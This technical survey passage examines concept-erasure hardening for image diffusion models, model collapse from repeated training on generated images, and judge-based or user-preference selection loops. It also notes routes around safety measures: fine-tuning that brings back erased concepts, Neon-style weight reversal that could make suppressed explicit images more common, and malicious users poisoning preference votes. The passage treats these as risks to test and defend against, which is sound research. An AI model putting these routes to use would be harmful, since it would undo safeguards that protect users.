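*Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) adds a hardening step after erasure. The developer chooses harmless concepts that look like the erased one, records the network's internal activity while it processes them, and finds the main directions of that activity. The developer then trains the model for another 100 steps without updating it along those directions. The hardening takes about six minutes.

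The paper claims that this prevents later fine-tuning from undoing the erasure, which is more than its results show. The method restricts only the developer's hardening updates, not what someone else does to the model later. The team tested the method on two harmless concepts, Van Gogh's style and golf balls, by fine-tuning the hardened models in stages. They counted a concept as having returned if a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and a second measure gave the same result.

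- Van Gogh's style, which had come back after one version of ESD, no longer did. The classifier's peak rate fell from 71.4% to 28.6%, just under the limit.
- Golf balls still came back after the same version of ESD, though later than before. Choosing harmless concepts that look similar, such as pearls and eggs, delayed the return more than choosing other sports balls.
- Golf balls came back just as early after the other version of ESD, whatever settings the team tried.
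- UCE had failed to erase golf balls in the first place, and hardening made no difference.

An older defence, Meta-Unlearning, prepares the model during erasure so that attempts to restore the concept also ruin related harmless ones. Aladawi and colleagues say it takes about two hours on more expensive hardware and can't distinguish an attack from a customer's legitimate fine-tuning. The choice of erasure method may matter more than either defence. Receler, which trains small added modules against prompts designed to bring the concept back, kept both concepts below the limit without any hardening. This result may not hold for nudity or violence, which take many more forms than a golf ball.

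## What repeated training on a model's own images does

Methods such as D3PO train a generator on its own images for several rounds, with a judge deciding which images to reward. Most research on the risks of repeated training covers a simpler case, in which each model trains on its predecessor's images without a judge. Researchers call the resulting damage model collapse or, by analogy with mad cow disease, model autophagy disorder (MAD).

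### A worked example

Suppose each image is a single number, such as its brightness, and real images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer draws $n$ real images and fits a bell curve by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable:

$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i,\qquad \hat v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\hat\mu)^2$$

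The developer then draws $n$ new images from the fitted curve, discards the old ones and fits again. The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. If $v_t$ is the variance after $t$ rounds, then

$$\mathbb{E}[v_{t+1}\mid v_t]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)v_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}[v_t]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}$$

With $n=100$, each round removes 1% of the variance on average, so after 100 rounds an average of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, remains. The median run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance happened to grow pull the average up. The mean also drifts, typically ending about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from its starting point. The final model therefore draws a narrow range of images centred on an arbitrary point.

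Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the variance estimate correct on average, but Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* that the variance still goes to zero. This happens because the random gains and losses multiply, so a 10% gain followed by a 10% loss leaves 99% of the original variance. In the median run with $n=100$, about 36% remains after 100 rounds. Correcting the bias does slow the collapse, as *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) also reports.

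All of this damage comes from drawing a finite number of images, so larger samples reduce it. With $n=10{,}000$, about 99% of the variance remains on average after 100 rounds. If finite sampling were the only problem, a developer training on millions of images for a few rounds could ignore it.

### Poor fit and biased sampling

Real generators make two further kinds of error. One is poor fit, which occurs when a network can't represent the real images exactly or training doesn't find the best weights. More samples won't necessarily fix that. Alemohammad and colleagues trained a series of StyleGAN2 face generators, each on its predecessor's images, and a faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger with every generation. They suggest that the network's design may cause the pattern. If so, each new model would add to the pattern it learned from the last.

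The other error comes from sampling that favours typical images. Developers often do this on purpose because typical images tend to look better. In the bell-curve example, Alemohammad and colleagues represent this bias by multiplying the variance by a number $\lambda$ before each new sample, where $\lambda=1$ means faithful sampling. At $\lambda=0.9$ and $n=100$, about 32% of the variance remains on average after ten rounds. Finite samples alone would take about 115 rounds to reduce the variance that much.

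Classifier-free guidance has a similar effect. For diffusion models, the team's $\lambda$ is $1/g$, where $g$ is the guidance scale, so a scale of 2 corresponds to $\lambda=0.5$. This conversion is only meant to make different generators comparable, and a guidance scale of 2 doesn't literally halve the variance of the images. But text-to-image generators often use scales well above 2, so a developer who trains on guided samples should expect to lose variety much faster than the finite-sample calculation suggests.

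### Three ways to supply the training data

Alemohammad and colleagues compared three training loops. In each, they trained the first model on real images only and every later model from scratch.

| Loop | Training data for each later model | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | Images from the previous model | Quality or variety fell steadily |
| Fixed real data | The original real images plus generated ones | The same decline, but slower |
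| Fresh real data | New real images plus images from the previous model | Performance settled at a level set by the mix |

Quality was measured by precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and variety by recall, the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. These terms have different meanings when applied to classifiers.

For the synthetic-only loop, the team trained StyleGAN2 on 70,000 photographs of faces and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. Each later model learned from the same number of generated images. With faithful sampling, quality and variety both fell, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. When sampling favoured typical images, the digits stayed legible but lost variety until the model produced essentially one version of each. Checking those digits one at a time would not have revealed the loss.

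Keeping the original photographs didn't prevent the decline. In the StyleGAN2 version of the fixed-data loop, the training set also included the pictures from every earlier generation, so by the sixth generation it held 70,000 photographs and 350,000 generated pictures. The distance between generated and real images was still rising, and the cross-hatching had returned in a weaker form.

Adding new real data in each round changed the outcome. The team trained the digit model on 2,000 new real images and 2,000 generated ones per round, and varied the number of real images used to train the first model. After a few rounds, the models reached the same quality regardless of that number, so a bad early model does no lasting harm if enough new real data keeps arriving.

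In the bell-curve version of this loop, adding a modest number of generated images helped, because they carried information from real images that earlier models had seen. Adding more than a certain number made the model worse, and that number was lower when sampling favoured typical images. With such sampling, enlarging the dataset while keeping the same mix of real and generated images eventually stopped helping much.

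The term "model collapse" comes from work that Shumailov and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They also used the bell-curve argument to explain how a model first loses rare cases and eventually almost all variety. According to Alemohammad and colleagues, a 2023 version of the work tested variational autoencoders (an older kind of generator), mixtures of bell curves and language models, all with faithful sampling. The experiments with biased sampling are more relevant to image generators that use guidance.

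### From new images to copies

Variance can be a poor measure of how this training degrades a model. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that diffusion models repeatedly trained on only synthetic images gradually shift from making new images to copying their training images.

The team used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and trained a small diffusion model from scratch in each round on the previous model's output. To detect copying, they measured how far each generated image was from its nearest training image. With $\mathcal{D}_n$ for the training images in round $n$, $\mathcal{G}_n$ for the images the resulting model generated, and $\kappa$ for the distance between two images, the score is

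$$\mathrm{GS}(n)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_n|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{G}_n}\;\min_{z\in\mathcal{D}_n}\kappa(x,z)$$

A score near zero means the model is copying. The team ran the loop with six dataset sizes, from 1,024 to 32,768 images. The score fell almost exponentially from round to round, more slowly for larger datasets. With 1,024 images, the model copied from the first round, while with 32,768 the first models drew new pictures and later ones could only copy.

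The variance of the generated images fell only slightly, because the images had gathered into many small clusters spread over roughly the same range as before. A thousand images in fifty tight clusters can have nearly the same variance as a thousand spread evenly, but they contain far fewer distinct pictures. A developer who monitored only variance would therefore have missed most of the loss of variety. The loss showed up in the average distance between neighbouring images, which had become small after ten rounds.

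Clusters probably make copying easier because a cluster of near-identical pictures works like one picture repeated many times. OpenAI had found the same link when it searched DALL·E 2's predecessors for copied images. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the spread of the training set, measured as entropy, and the logarithm of the copying score. Some of that correlation arises because they calculate both quantities from distances between nearby images. They acknowledge that they haven't explained why the images cluster.

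In a synthetic-only loop, every model after the first trains only on generated images. But if the first model memorised its photographs, as the one trained on 1,024 images did, later models can pass those copies on. In that case, the images didn't look noticeably worse over the rounds, but duplicates appeared and some of the original images disappeared. Developers should therefore check the quality of generated images and also compare them with each other and with the training set.

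### Retraining a model or reusing a fixed one

*A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (Vats, Crandall and Goree, 2026) studies two kinds of feedback loop. One repeatedly trains a model on its own images, while the other leaves the model unchanged and feeds each output back as the next input. The paper describes each loop as a Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present one.

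| Loop | Does the model change? | What goes round the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion without labels | Yes, the team retrains it from scratch | A dataset of generated images |
| Diffusion with class labels | Yes, the team retrains it from scratch | A dataset of generated images |
| Latent feedback | No | Features that a classifier extracts from generated images |
| CycleGAN | No | One image, translated back and forth between horse and zebra |

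Only the two retraining loops can damage a generator. In the other two, the images may deteriorate, but the model doesn't change. Someone who edits the same picture fifty times may end up with a poor one, but that doesn't affect the next user. A provider that blocks a picture or makes a guided second attempt also leaves the model unchanged.

Vats and colleagues ran the diffusion loops on handwritten digits and on ImageNet-5, a more varied set of photographs. In each round they measured how much the images had changed since the previous round and since the start. With labels, the retrained digit models still produced recognisable digits but repeated a few templates. On ImageNet-5, the objects were mostly unrecognisable within five rounds, and the images ended as simple textures or blobs of colour. They attribute the difference to how easily the data can be compressed. That is plausible, but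 the experiment can't establish it because it used only two datasets, which differ in many other ways.

In most of the diffusion loops, the images eventually almost stopped changing from one round to the next. This doesn't mean the images were good, since a model that draws only coloured blobs also changes very little. The loop without labels was still drifting after 100 generations, although the team classes it among the processes that eventually settle. The Markov description also doesn't directly fit a loop that keeps all its earlier images, because the next model then depends on the whole history, not just the latest dataset.

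### When repeated training stays stable

Theoretical work suggests that collapse is not inevitable. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, Bertrand and colleagues proved that repeated training can be stable if the first model is accurate enough and real images remain a large enough share of the data in every round. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) adds that Bertrand and colleagues fine-tune an existing model in each round, whereas Alemohammad and colleagues train from scratch.

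Stability here means that training shrinks old errors enough to offset the new ones it adds. Suppose each round of training on a mix with plenty of real images keeps 60% of the existing error and adds one new unit. The error then levels off at 2.5 units, where each round removes one unit and adds another. If training amplified the existing error instead, the total would grow without limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the final model will be as good as the first, and it wouldn't apply to D3PO's ten rounds, which used only generated pictures.

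Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when developers add generated data to the existing data instead of replacing it. According to Shi and colleagues, they proved for linear regression, a simple kind of prediction, that the error then stays bounded. The bell curve shows why. Assume for simplicity that the variance is known and stays at 1, so that only the mean can go wrong. If each round replaces the data, the mean takes a fresh random step with variance $1/n$ every time. If each round adds a batch of $n$ images to the pool, the batch in round $k$ makes up only $1/k$ of the pool, so it moves the mean only $1/k$ as far. After $T$ rounds, counting the fit to real data as the first, the expected squared errors are

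$$\text{replace: }\frac{T}{n},\qquad \text{accumulate: }\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\approx\frac{1.64}{n}$$

Replacing the data each round multiplies the error by 100 after 100 rounds, while accumulating it raises the error by at most about 64%, no matter how many rounds are run. Dey and Donoho later showed that a similar bound holds for a broad class of statistical models.

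This calculation assumes faithful sampling. Suppose instead that each new batch has only 80% of the current model's variance ($\lambda=0.8$), and that the batches are so large that random error doesn't matter. The table shows how much of the original variance remains.

| | Replace the data | Accumulate the data |
|---|---|---|
| 10th model | 13% | 67% |
| 100th model | almost none | 43% |

Keeping the old data helps a lot, but the variance still falls slowly towards zero because each new batch varies less than the data already collected. A developer who trains on guided images can't assume that doing so will be enough to prevent this loss.

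Given these assumptions, the experiments and the theorems conflict less than they seem to. Alemohammad and colleagues saw quality fall even when data accumulated, and concluded that accumulation only delays the decline. But their StyleGAN2 loop ran for six generations, too few to tell whether the decline would level off. Shi and colleagues also saw the shift towards copying in accumulating loops, and say that fewer than ten rounds are too few to tell whether it levels off.

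Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues found what they call strong model collapse even when generated data made up a small fraction of the total, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that error stays bounded. Both can be true, because a model can be permanently worse than one trained on real data alone without its error growing indefinitely. Even bounded error may be too high for a developer to release the next version.

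Keeping all the data also means each round requires more compute than the last. A common compromise is to draw a fixed-size training set at random from everything collected so far, but the share of real images then shrinks each round, falling to an eighth by the eighth round.

Shi and colleagues chose training images by repeatedly adding whichever image was farthest from those already chosen. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the eighth-round FID from 75.7 to 44.7. On a set of face photographs, 65% of the images the method chose in the eighth round were real. It selected them without using labels for which were real, because the generated images had clustered together. Much of the benefit may therefore come from restoring real data. The team also warns that the method can choose an unnaturally wide spread of images.

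### The August 2026 review

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) recommends starting with a strong model, keeping real data in every round, and accumulating data instead of replacing it. These recommendations agree with the conditions above, but the review doesn't test them again. Its table of studies also lists the title of Gerstgrasser and colleagues' paper under the reference number of the *Nature* paper, so the review is a poor check on the accumulation result.

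The review suggests limits of 60% to 90% generated data for low-risk creative work such as images, and 10% or less for medical, legal or financial uses. It cites no experiments that establish these figures, and they are hard to reconcile with its statement that even a small proportion can cause collapse. Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible, but training recovered from poor starting models in the fresh-data experiments of Alemohammad and colleagues, and a developer who has kept the old weights can go back to them. The safe share of generated data depends on the starting model, the sampling settings and the number of rounds, so developers have to measure it for their own loop.

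### Using the damage as a signal

If training on its own pictures makes a generator worse in a consistent direction, moving the other way might make it better. Alemohammad, Humayun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data*, introduced a method that does this, called SIMS:

1. The developer generates a set of images from the original diffusion model.
2. A copy of the model trains on those images for a while and gets slightly worse.
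3. At every sampling step, both models estimate the score (the direction that makes the image more probable).
4. The sampler extrapolates from the worse estimate through the better one.

With $s_r$ for the original model's score and $s_s$ for that of the copy trained on synthetic images, the sampler uses

$$s_{\text{SIMS}}=s_r-\omega(s_s-s_r)=(1+\omega)\,s_r-\omega\,s_s$$

The strength $\omega$ is zero for ordinary sampling. If the original model estimates 0.50 for some value and the copy estimates 0.60, the sampler uses 0.43 at $\omega=0.7$. This is the same kind of extrapolation as classifier-free guidance, but with a damaged copy's prediction in place of the model's prediction without a prompt.

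SIMS improved image quality considerably. On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels, the original model had an FID of 2.56. Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own pictures worsened this to 6.07, while SIMS used the same pictures to improve it to 1.73. SIMS also improved the FID from 1.97 to 1.33 on CIFAR-10, and from 2.39 to 1.03 on small photographs of faces. A rival method, which uses a smaller and less trained model as the bad example, did better than SIMS on the 512 × 512 ImageNet pictures, with an FID of 1.34. SIMS runs two networks at each step, which roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling.

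The team describes SIMS as the first method that lets a model train repeatedly on its own output without going MAD. The evidence is a training loop of 100 generations on a two-dimensional bell curve, with 1,000 real points in every generation. The table shows the final model's distance from the real data divided by the first model's distance, so a value of 1 means no decline.

| Generated points added per round | Ordinary training | SIMS at its best setting |
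|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1.71 | 0.996 |
| 250 | 2.46 | 1.013 |
| 500 | 3.99 | 1.078 |
| 1,000 | 6.69 | 1.204 |

SIMS prevented nearly all the damage when generated points were a fifth of the data or less. When they were half the data, the final model was 20% farther from the real data than the first model was, still far better than with ordinary training. The corresponding image experiments covered only one generation of contaminated data, so they don't show what happens over many rounds. Using SIMS also requires finding the best strength, which the team could do in this experiment by comparing every setting with the known answer.

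Alemohammad, Wang and Baraniuk (2025), in *Neon*, apply the same idea to the weights instead of the sampling steps. The developer generates some images, briefly fine-tunes a copy of the model on them, and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0+w\,(\theta_0-\theta_1)$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the original weights, $\theta_1$ are the weights after self-training, and $w$ sets how far to move in reverse. The resulting single model samples as fast as the original. Unlike SIMS, Neon also works on autoregressive models. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, it improved the FID of a strong autoregressive model from 1.28 to 1.02, using 0.36% more training compute. Neon can work with as few as 1,000 generated images.

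The explanation depends on biased sampling. A sampler that favours typical images produces a training set with too many of them, so self-training shifts the weights towards typical images. Reversing the shift gives more probability to images that the model had neglected. For a small step, the error on real data changes by approximately

$$\Delta R\approx w\,\alpha\,s+\frac{(w\alpha)^2}{2}\,q$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the self-training step, $s$ measures how far the gradients for real and generated data agree, and $q$ is the curvature of the error in that direction. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, $s$ is negative and a small reversal helps. With positive curvature, too large a reversal makes the second term win and the model gets worse.

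The theory also predicts when Neon will fail. If the sampler favours unusual images, as an autoregressive model does when its temperature (the randomness of its token choices) is above 1, then $s$ is positive for a good model. In that case, reversing the self-training update would make the model worse, while ordinary self-training would improve it. Even when Neon works, it increases variety but somewhat lowers the quality of individual images. *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) describes a newer method that leaves the generator's weights unchanged and trains only a small added module on the generator's samples. The sampler then uses the difference between the module's rough prediction and the generator's final one as guidance.

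SIMS and Neon are reported to improve image quality, but they could weaken a safety correction. Suppose fine-tuning has made explicit pictures rare without removing them. The generator's own samples would then be almost entirely harmless, and training on them would make explicit pictures rarer still. Neon reverses that change, so it might make explicit pictures more common. Whether this happens needs testing, so a developer who applies either method after a safety correction should measure harm again.

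### Collapse in deployed generators

Generated images already reach the training data of widely used models, which is part of what collapse requires. Alemohammad and colleagues found pictures from several earlier generators, including DALL·E, in LAION-5B, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. This doesn't show that the pictures made Stable Diffusion worse, and training on a few generated images among billions is very different from training repeatedly on mostly synthetic data.

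The greasy look that Meituan's team traced to AI-generated training images is closer to direct evidence, but it arose within one model's training rather than over successive generations of models. The team also noticed the problem and removed the images, a correction that the loops in the experiments don't allow for.

The experiments also differ from commercial practice in that they mostly use small images and models, have no written prompts, and feed each model's output straight to the next without anyone checking it. Commercial developers add new photographs, filter their data and compare versions before release, all of which should slow or prevent collapse. According to two studies cited by Shi and colleagues, variance is lost too slowly to matter much in practice, but Shi and colleagues' own results on copying suggest that other kinds of damage appear sooner.

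Comparing successive releases of a commercial generator wouldn't show what training on its own images does, because the developer usually changes the network, the data and the sampling settings at the same time. Stronger guidance might make pictures more alike even without such training. A convincing test would require knowing the share of generated images in each version's training data, and training a second model in the same way without them. Outsiders can't run that test on Images 2.5, for example, because OpenAI doesn't give that share in the model's card.

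## What repeated selection by a judge does

In repeated training, a judge can keep broken or harmful pictures out of the data, but the judge's mistakes then affect every later round.

### The selection formula

When a model learns the accepted pictures perfectly, each image's new probability is proportional to its old one times its chance of acceptance, $a(x)$. Writing $p_t(x)$ for the probability that the model in round $t$ draws image $x$, and dividing by the share of all samples that pass, gives

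$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_y p_t(y)\,a(y)}$$

Applying this $n$ times gives

$$p_n(x)\propto p_0(x)\,a(x)^n$$

If the judge accepts two images at the same rate, their relative frequency never changes. If the rates differ, the gap compounds like interest.

The examples below assume perfect learning, so they show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

### Harm that the judge can't detect

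Suppose 90% of a generator's images are harmless, 8% are harmful in ways the judge usually detects, and 2% are harmful in ways it can't detect. The judge accepts the undetectable ones as often as harmless images.

| Kind of image | Acceptance rate | Start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 95% | 90% | 96.9% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| Harmful, detectable | 10% | 8% | 0.9% | 0.1% | almost none |
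| Harmful, undetectable | 95% | 2% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Two rounds of selection reduce total harm from 10% to about 2.3%, and further rounds barely reduce it. Harmful images that the judge can't detect make up a fifth of the harm at the start and 96% of it after two rounds. The judge's acceptance rate rises from 88% to almost 95%, the highest it can reach, so a developer who relies on that rate could conclude that the problem is solved.

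The result is worse if the judge accepts undetectable harm more often than harmless images. This could happen if its false alarms are mostly classical nudes and medical pictures, while the harmful images it misses look ordinary. If the judge accepts 99% of undetectable harm, total harm falls to about 2.5% after two rounds, then rises to 3.2% after ten.

A better judge helps more than extra rounds. If a second judge had a 50% chance of catching each harmful image that the first cannot detect, the share of such images would roughly halve every round. If it always caught only the same half, about 1.1% of images would remain harmful however long the loop ran.

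### Unequal treatment of harmless images

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of one group of harmless images, such as pictures of men, and 85% of another, equally common group, such as pictures of women. The second group's share of the two falls to 47% after one round, 36% after five and 10% after twenty. Each round lowers it by less than three percentage points, so a developer who compares each model only with the previous one could easily mistake the decline for noise.

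The safety filter for DALL·E 2's training data caused a similar skew, but OpenAI applied it only once, whereas the judge in a feedback loop filters every round.

Unequal detection also changes which harm remains. Suppose a judge catches 85% of harmful images of one group and 60% of harmful images of another, a gap similar to the one on OpenAI's card for its CSAM classifier. If harmful images of the two groups start out equally common, the less-detected group accounts for 88% of those remaining after two rounds. Harm has fallen for both groups, but much less for the less-detected one.

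### Retraining on the images that people prefer

Selection also happens outside safety work. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, shows users four pictures for each prompt, and they choose which to enlarge. JourneyDB, a public dataset, contains only the enlarged pictures, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices as well as from Midjourney. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows what happens when developers repeat this kind of selection.

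In their model, someone sees $K$ images and picks image $x_k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{r(x_j)}}$$

where the reward $r(x)$ is higher for images that people like more. The next model trains on the picked images. When $K$ is very large, the update is

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

which is the selection formula with $e^{r(x)}$ in place of $a(x)$. After $t$ rounds, the model's distribution is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, which is also the optimum for fine-tuning with a KL penalty of strength $\beta=1/t$. The effective penalty therefore weakens with every round, as it does when D3PO resets its reference model.

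A smaller $K$ slows this down, because choosing from $K$ images can raise an image's probability at most $K$-fold per round.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises towards its maximum while its variance falls to zero. For a judge that accepts or rejects single images, the corresponding result is exact:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[a]=\mathbb{E}_t[a]+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[a]}{\mathbb{E}_t[a]}$$

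The average acceptance rate rises as long as the judge is more likely to accept some images than others. Eventually the model produces only the images the judge is most likely to accept, in the same relative proportions as the first model did.

The variety that remains depends on how many images share the top score. A judge that accepts every harmless image at the same rate preserves the variety among them. But if the developer keeps only the safest-looking image out of every ten, they will keep choosing a meadow that scores 0.99 over a crowded beach that scores 0.95, although both are acceptable. For a safety loop, it's therefore better to keep a random selection of the images that pass than the ones with the highest scores.

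The team tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, using a flow-matching model (a close relative of a diffusion model). In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, and the team used simulated choices based on a classifier's scores to select 2,500 of them for retraining. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model generated almost nothing but aeroplanes within ten rounds.

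In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. The reward wasn't tied to any particular class, but the shares of the ten classes grew more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A safety judge could have the same effect if it were more confident that pictures of some groups are harmless.

### Mixing in real images

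The class shares stayed roughly even when Ferbach and colleagues mixed real photographs into the training data, two for every generated image. The average reward still rose at first, then levelled off.

Their theory explains why. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of generated to real images, and the first model matches the real data, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{real}})\le-\log\bigl(1-\lambda(K-1)\bigr)$$

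for every round, provided that $\lambda<1/(K-1)$. This condition means that generated images must make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. With four pictures per choice, the guarantee covers only loops with less than a quarter generated data, although loops outside that limit may also be stable.

In the example with two groups of harmless images, if half of every training set consists of real images split evenly between the groups, the second group's share settles at about 47% instead of shrinking towards zero.

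However, training on real images can reintroduce harm. In the first example, suppose half the training data is unfiltered real images, 8% of which are detectably harmful. Detectable harm then settles at about 4.2%, whereas selection alone would almost eliminate it. The developer should therefore filter the real images too. Any bias in that filter affects the model, but it doesn't compound, because the filter screens each real image only once.

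### How much demographic bias has grown in practice

The CIFAR-10 tests show that selection can create an imbalance between classes, and that real data can prevent nearly all of it. But the classes are animals and vehicles, so the tests don't show how fast a generator's pictures of people would become skewed.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) examines how people are depicted in a different kind of loop, where one model draws a picture, another describes it, and the description guides the next picture. In a small test, the researchers started from written prompts about emotions and ran five iterations for each. The people in the pictures were mostly young and female-presenting, and a disproportionate number had lighter skin. The test was too small for statistics, so the researchers treat it as an illustration, but they report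 that the direction matched the demographic drift in larger experiments that started from two image datasets.

Neither model's weights changed in that loop, and the test had no judge, so the drift came from biases the models already had. Retraining might strengthen the drift or have little further effect. Several pictures for "sadness" showed little more than a silhouette, so nobody could reliably label the person's apparent age, sex or ethnicity. A developer who counts only clear faces could miss this kind of change.

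### Why an imperfect judge can still help

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied how good a judge must be to prevent collapse. In their theory, the generator labels examples and gets a fraction $p$ of them wrong. The judge keeps a correctly labelled example with probability $\phi$ and a wrongly labelled one with probability $\psi$. Most of the kept labels are correct when $(1-p)\phi>p\psi$, or

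$$p<\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

With unlimited data, a simple classifier trained on the kept examples becomes perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below this limit, and learns the exact opposite of the truth if the rate is above it. If the judge keeps 95% of the correct labels and 10% of the wrong ones, the limit is about 90%, so even a generator that gets most labels wrong can supply useful training data.

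This result doesn't carry over directly to harmful images. A classifier can learn the right rule even when 3% of its labels are wrong, because the correct labels far outnumber the wrong ones. But a generator learns to reproduce its training images, so if 3% of them are harmful, about 3% of its output will be too.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a model can select its own best work. They trained a network to calculate the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task whose answers are easy to check. Its ordinary answer was correct 20% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was correct 60% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct only 19% of the time, so the model's own probabilities didn't help identify the correct answers. In the codebook method, the model instead judges its own finished pictures, and the tests against human labels suggest that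 this works better.

A stronger model isn't always a better judge. Training on news summaries written by the language model Llama-2 gave worse results when the newer Llama-3 selected the summaries than when Llama-2 did. A developer should test a judge on outputs from the generator it will judge, rather than rely on the judge's general reputation.

### Early gains and later drift

A judge with a consistent error can improve a model for several rounds and then make it worse. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, show this for linear regression, which predicts a number $y$ from measurements $x$ as $x^\top\theta$. The true weights are $\theta^\star$, while the judge's idea of them centres on $\theta_c$. The judge accepts a generated data point if

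$$|y-x^\top\theta_c|\le r\lVert x\rVert+\sigma_c$$

where $r$ sets how strict the judge is and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. After one round, the new model's error has two parts. One comes from random variation in the generated data and shrinks as the developer generates more. The other comes from the judge's bias and the first model's errors, and more data doesn't remove it.

In the short term, the judge can improve the model by supplying information that the original data lacked. Over many rounds, the model converges to $\theta_c$ regardless of where it started. Changing $r$ affects how fast it converges, but not to what. The early gains last only if the judge is unbiased.

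Suppose the correct value of some weight is 10, the first model's value is 8, and the judge's is 11. As the model moves from 8 towards 11, its error falls from 2 to zero, then grows to 1. A developer would get the best result by stopping at 10, but couldn't identify that point from the judge's scores, which keep improving until the model reaches 11.

This theory predicts more drift than the selection formula does. The formula assumes perfect learning, so images with the same chance of being accepted keep their original proportions relative to each other. In the regression, each new model produces data on both sides of the judge's cut-off. The judge removes more from the side farther from its own centre, and the next model shifts a little further. Real generators don't learn perfectly either, so they may also drift towards the middle of what the judge accepts.

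Yi and colleagues also tested handwritten digits, starting with a variational autoencoder trained on only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of retraining on filtered outputs, its digits were sharp and looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the filter, the digits deteriorated badly and lost their variety. This is good evidence that a judge can prevent collapse, but legible digits are a much simpler target than harmless pictures.

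### Whether to keep easy or difficult images

A developer who can't train on every accepted image also has to decide which ones to keep. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, compare easy examples, which lie far from the boundary between two categories, with hard ones, which lie close to it. For a simple classifier with plenty of data and an excellent judge, they prove that keeping the hard examples works better when the generator that supplies the labels is also excellent, and keeping the easy ones works better when that generator makes many mistakes.

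This answers the question of which examples to keep once the developer has decided how many. In simulations that compared keeping hard examples with keeping random ones, discarding any data was often a mistake. Training on everything worked best when data was scarce or the generator was poor. Keeping a small selection of hard examples worked best only when data was plentiful and the generator was strong.

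In a safety loop, hard examples would be harmless pictures close to the boundary, such as swimwear and medical illustrations. The theory, which describes classifiers, might suggest starting with clearly harmless pictures and adding borderline ones as the generator improves. But a generator that trains for several rounds on clearly harmless ones alone may stop drawing borderline ones. Judges also make more mistakes near the boundary, so the assumption of an excellent judge is least realistic there. It would be safer to have people check a small set of borderline pictures and to include that set in every round.

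### Malicious users

When user choices decide which images a generator trains on, some users may try to influence it. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extend the model of Ferbach and colleagues to a loop in which a fraction $\phi$ of the choices come from malicious users. These users follow their own reward, $\tilde r$, instead of the genuine one, $r$. When people choose among many images, the average of $e^{r}$ changes in each round by

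$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]}+\phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}[e^{r},e^{\tilde r}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

The first term is the improvement from honest users' choices and is never negative. The second is positive if malicious users tend to pick images that honest users also like, in which case the model still improves. If malicious users tend to pick images that honest users dislike, the second term is negative, and the model improves only if the first term is larger in magnitude. The model can still improve with a few malicious users, but steady improvement is no longer guaranteed.

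In tests on CIFAR-10, Wei and Zhang altered 20% of the preference comparisons. When they made the changes at random, the results varied a lot from run to run, and in the example they show, the model still drew a reasonable share of the preferred classes. When they chose the changes to do as much damage as possible, the model ended up drawing mostly the least-preferred classes. Image quality didn't noticeably fall, so checking quality would not have revealed the problem.

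Adding real photographs moved the class shares towards those of the real data, but not towards what honest users preferred. Removing unusual votes may also remove the genuine preferences of a minority. A developer can limit the damage by using votes to choose only among images that a separate safety judge has already accepted. Coordinated voting could then still distort the generator's style or variety, but it couldn't get a rejected image into the training data.

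### Several preferences at once

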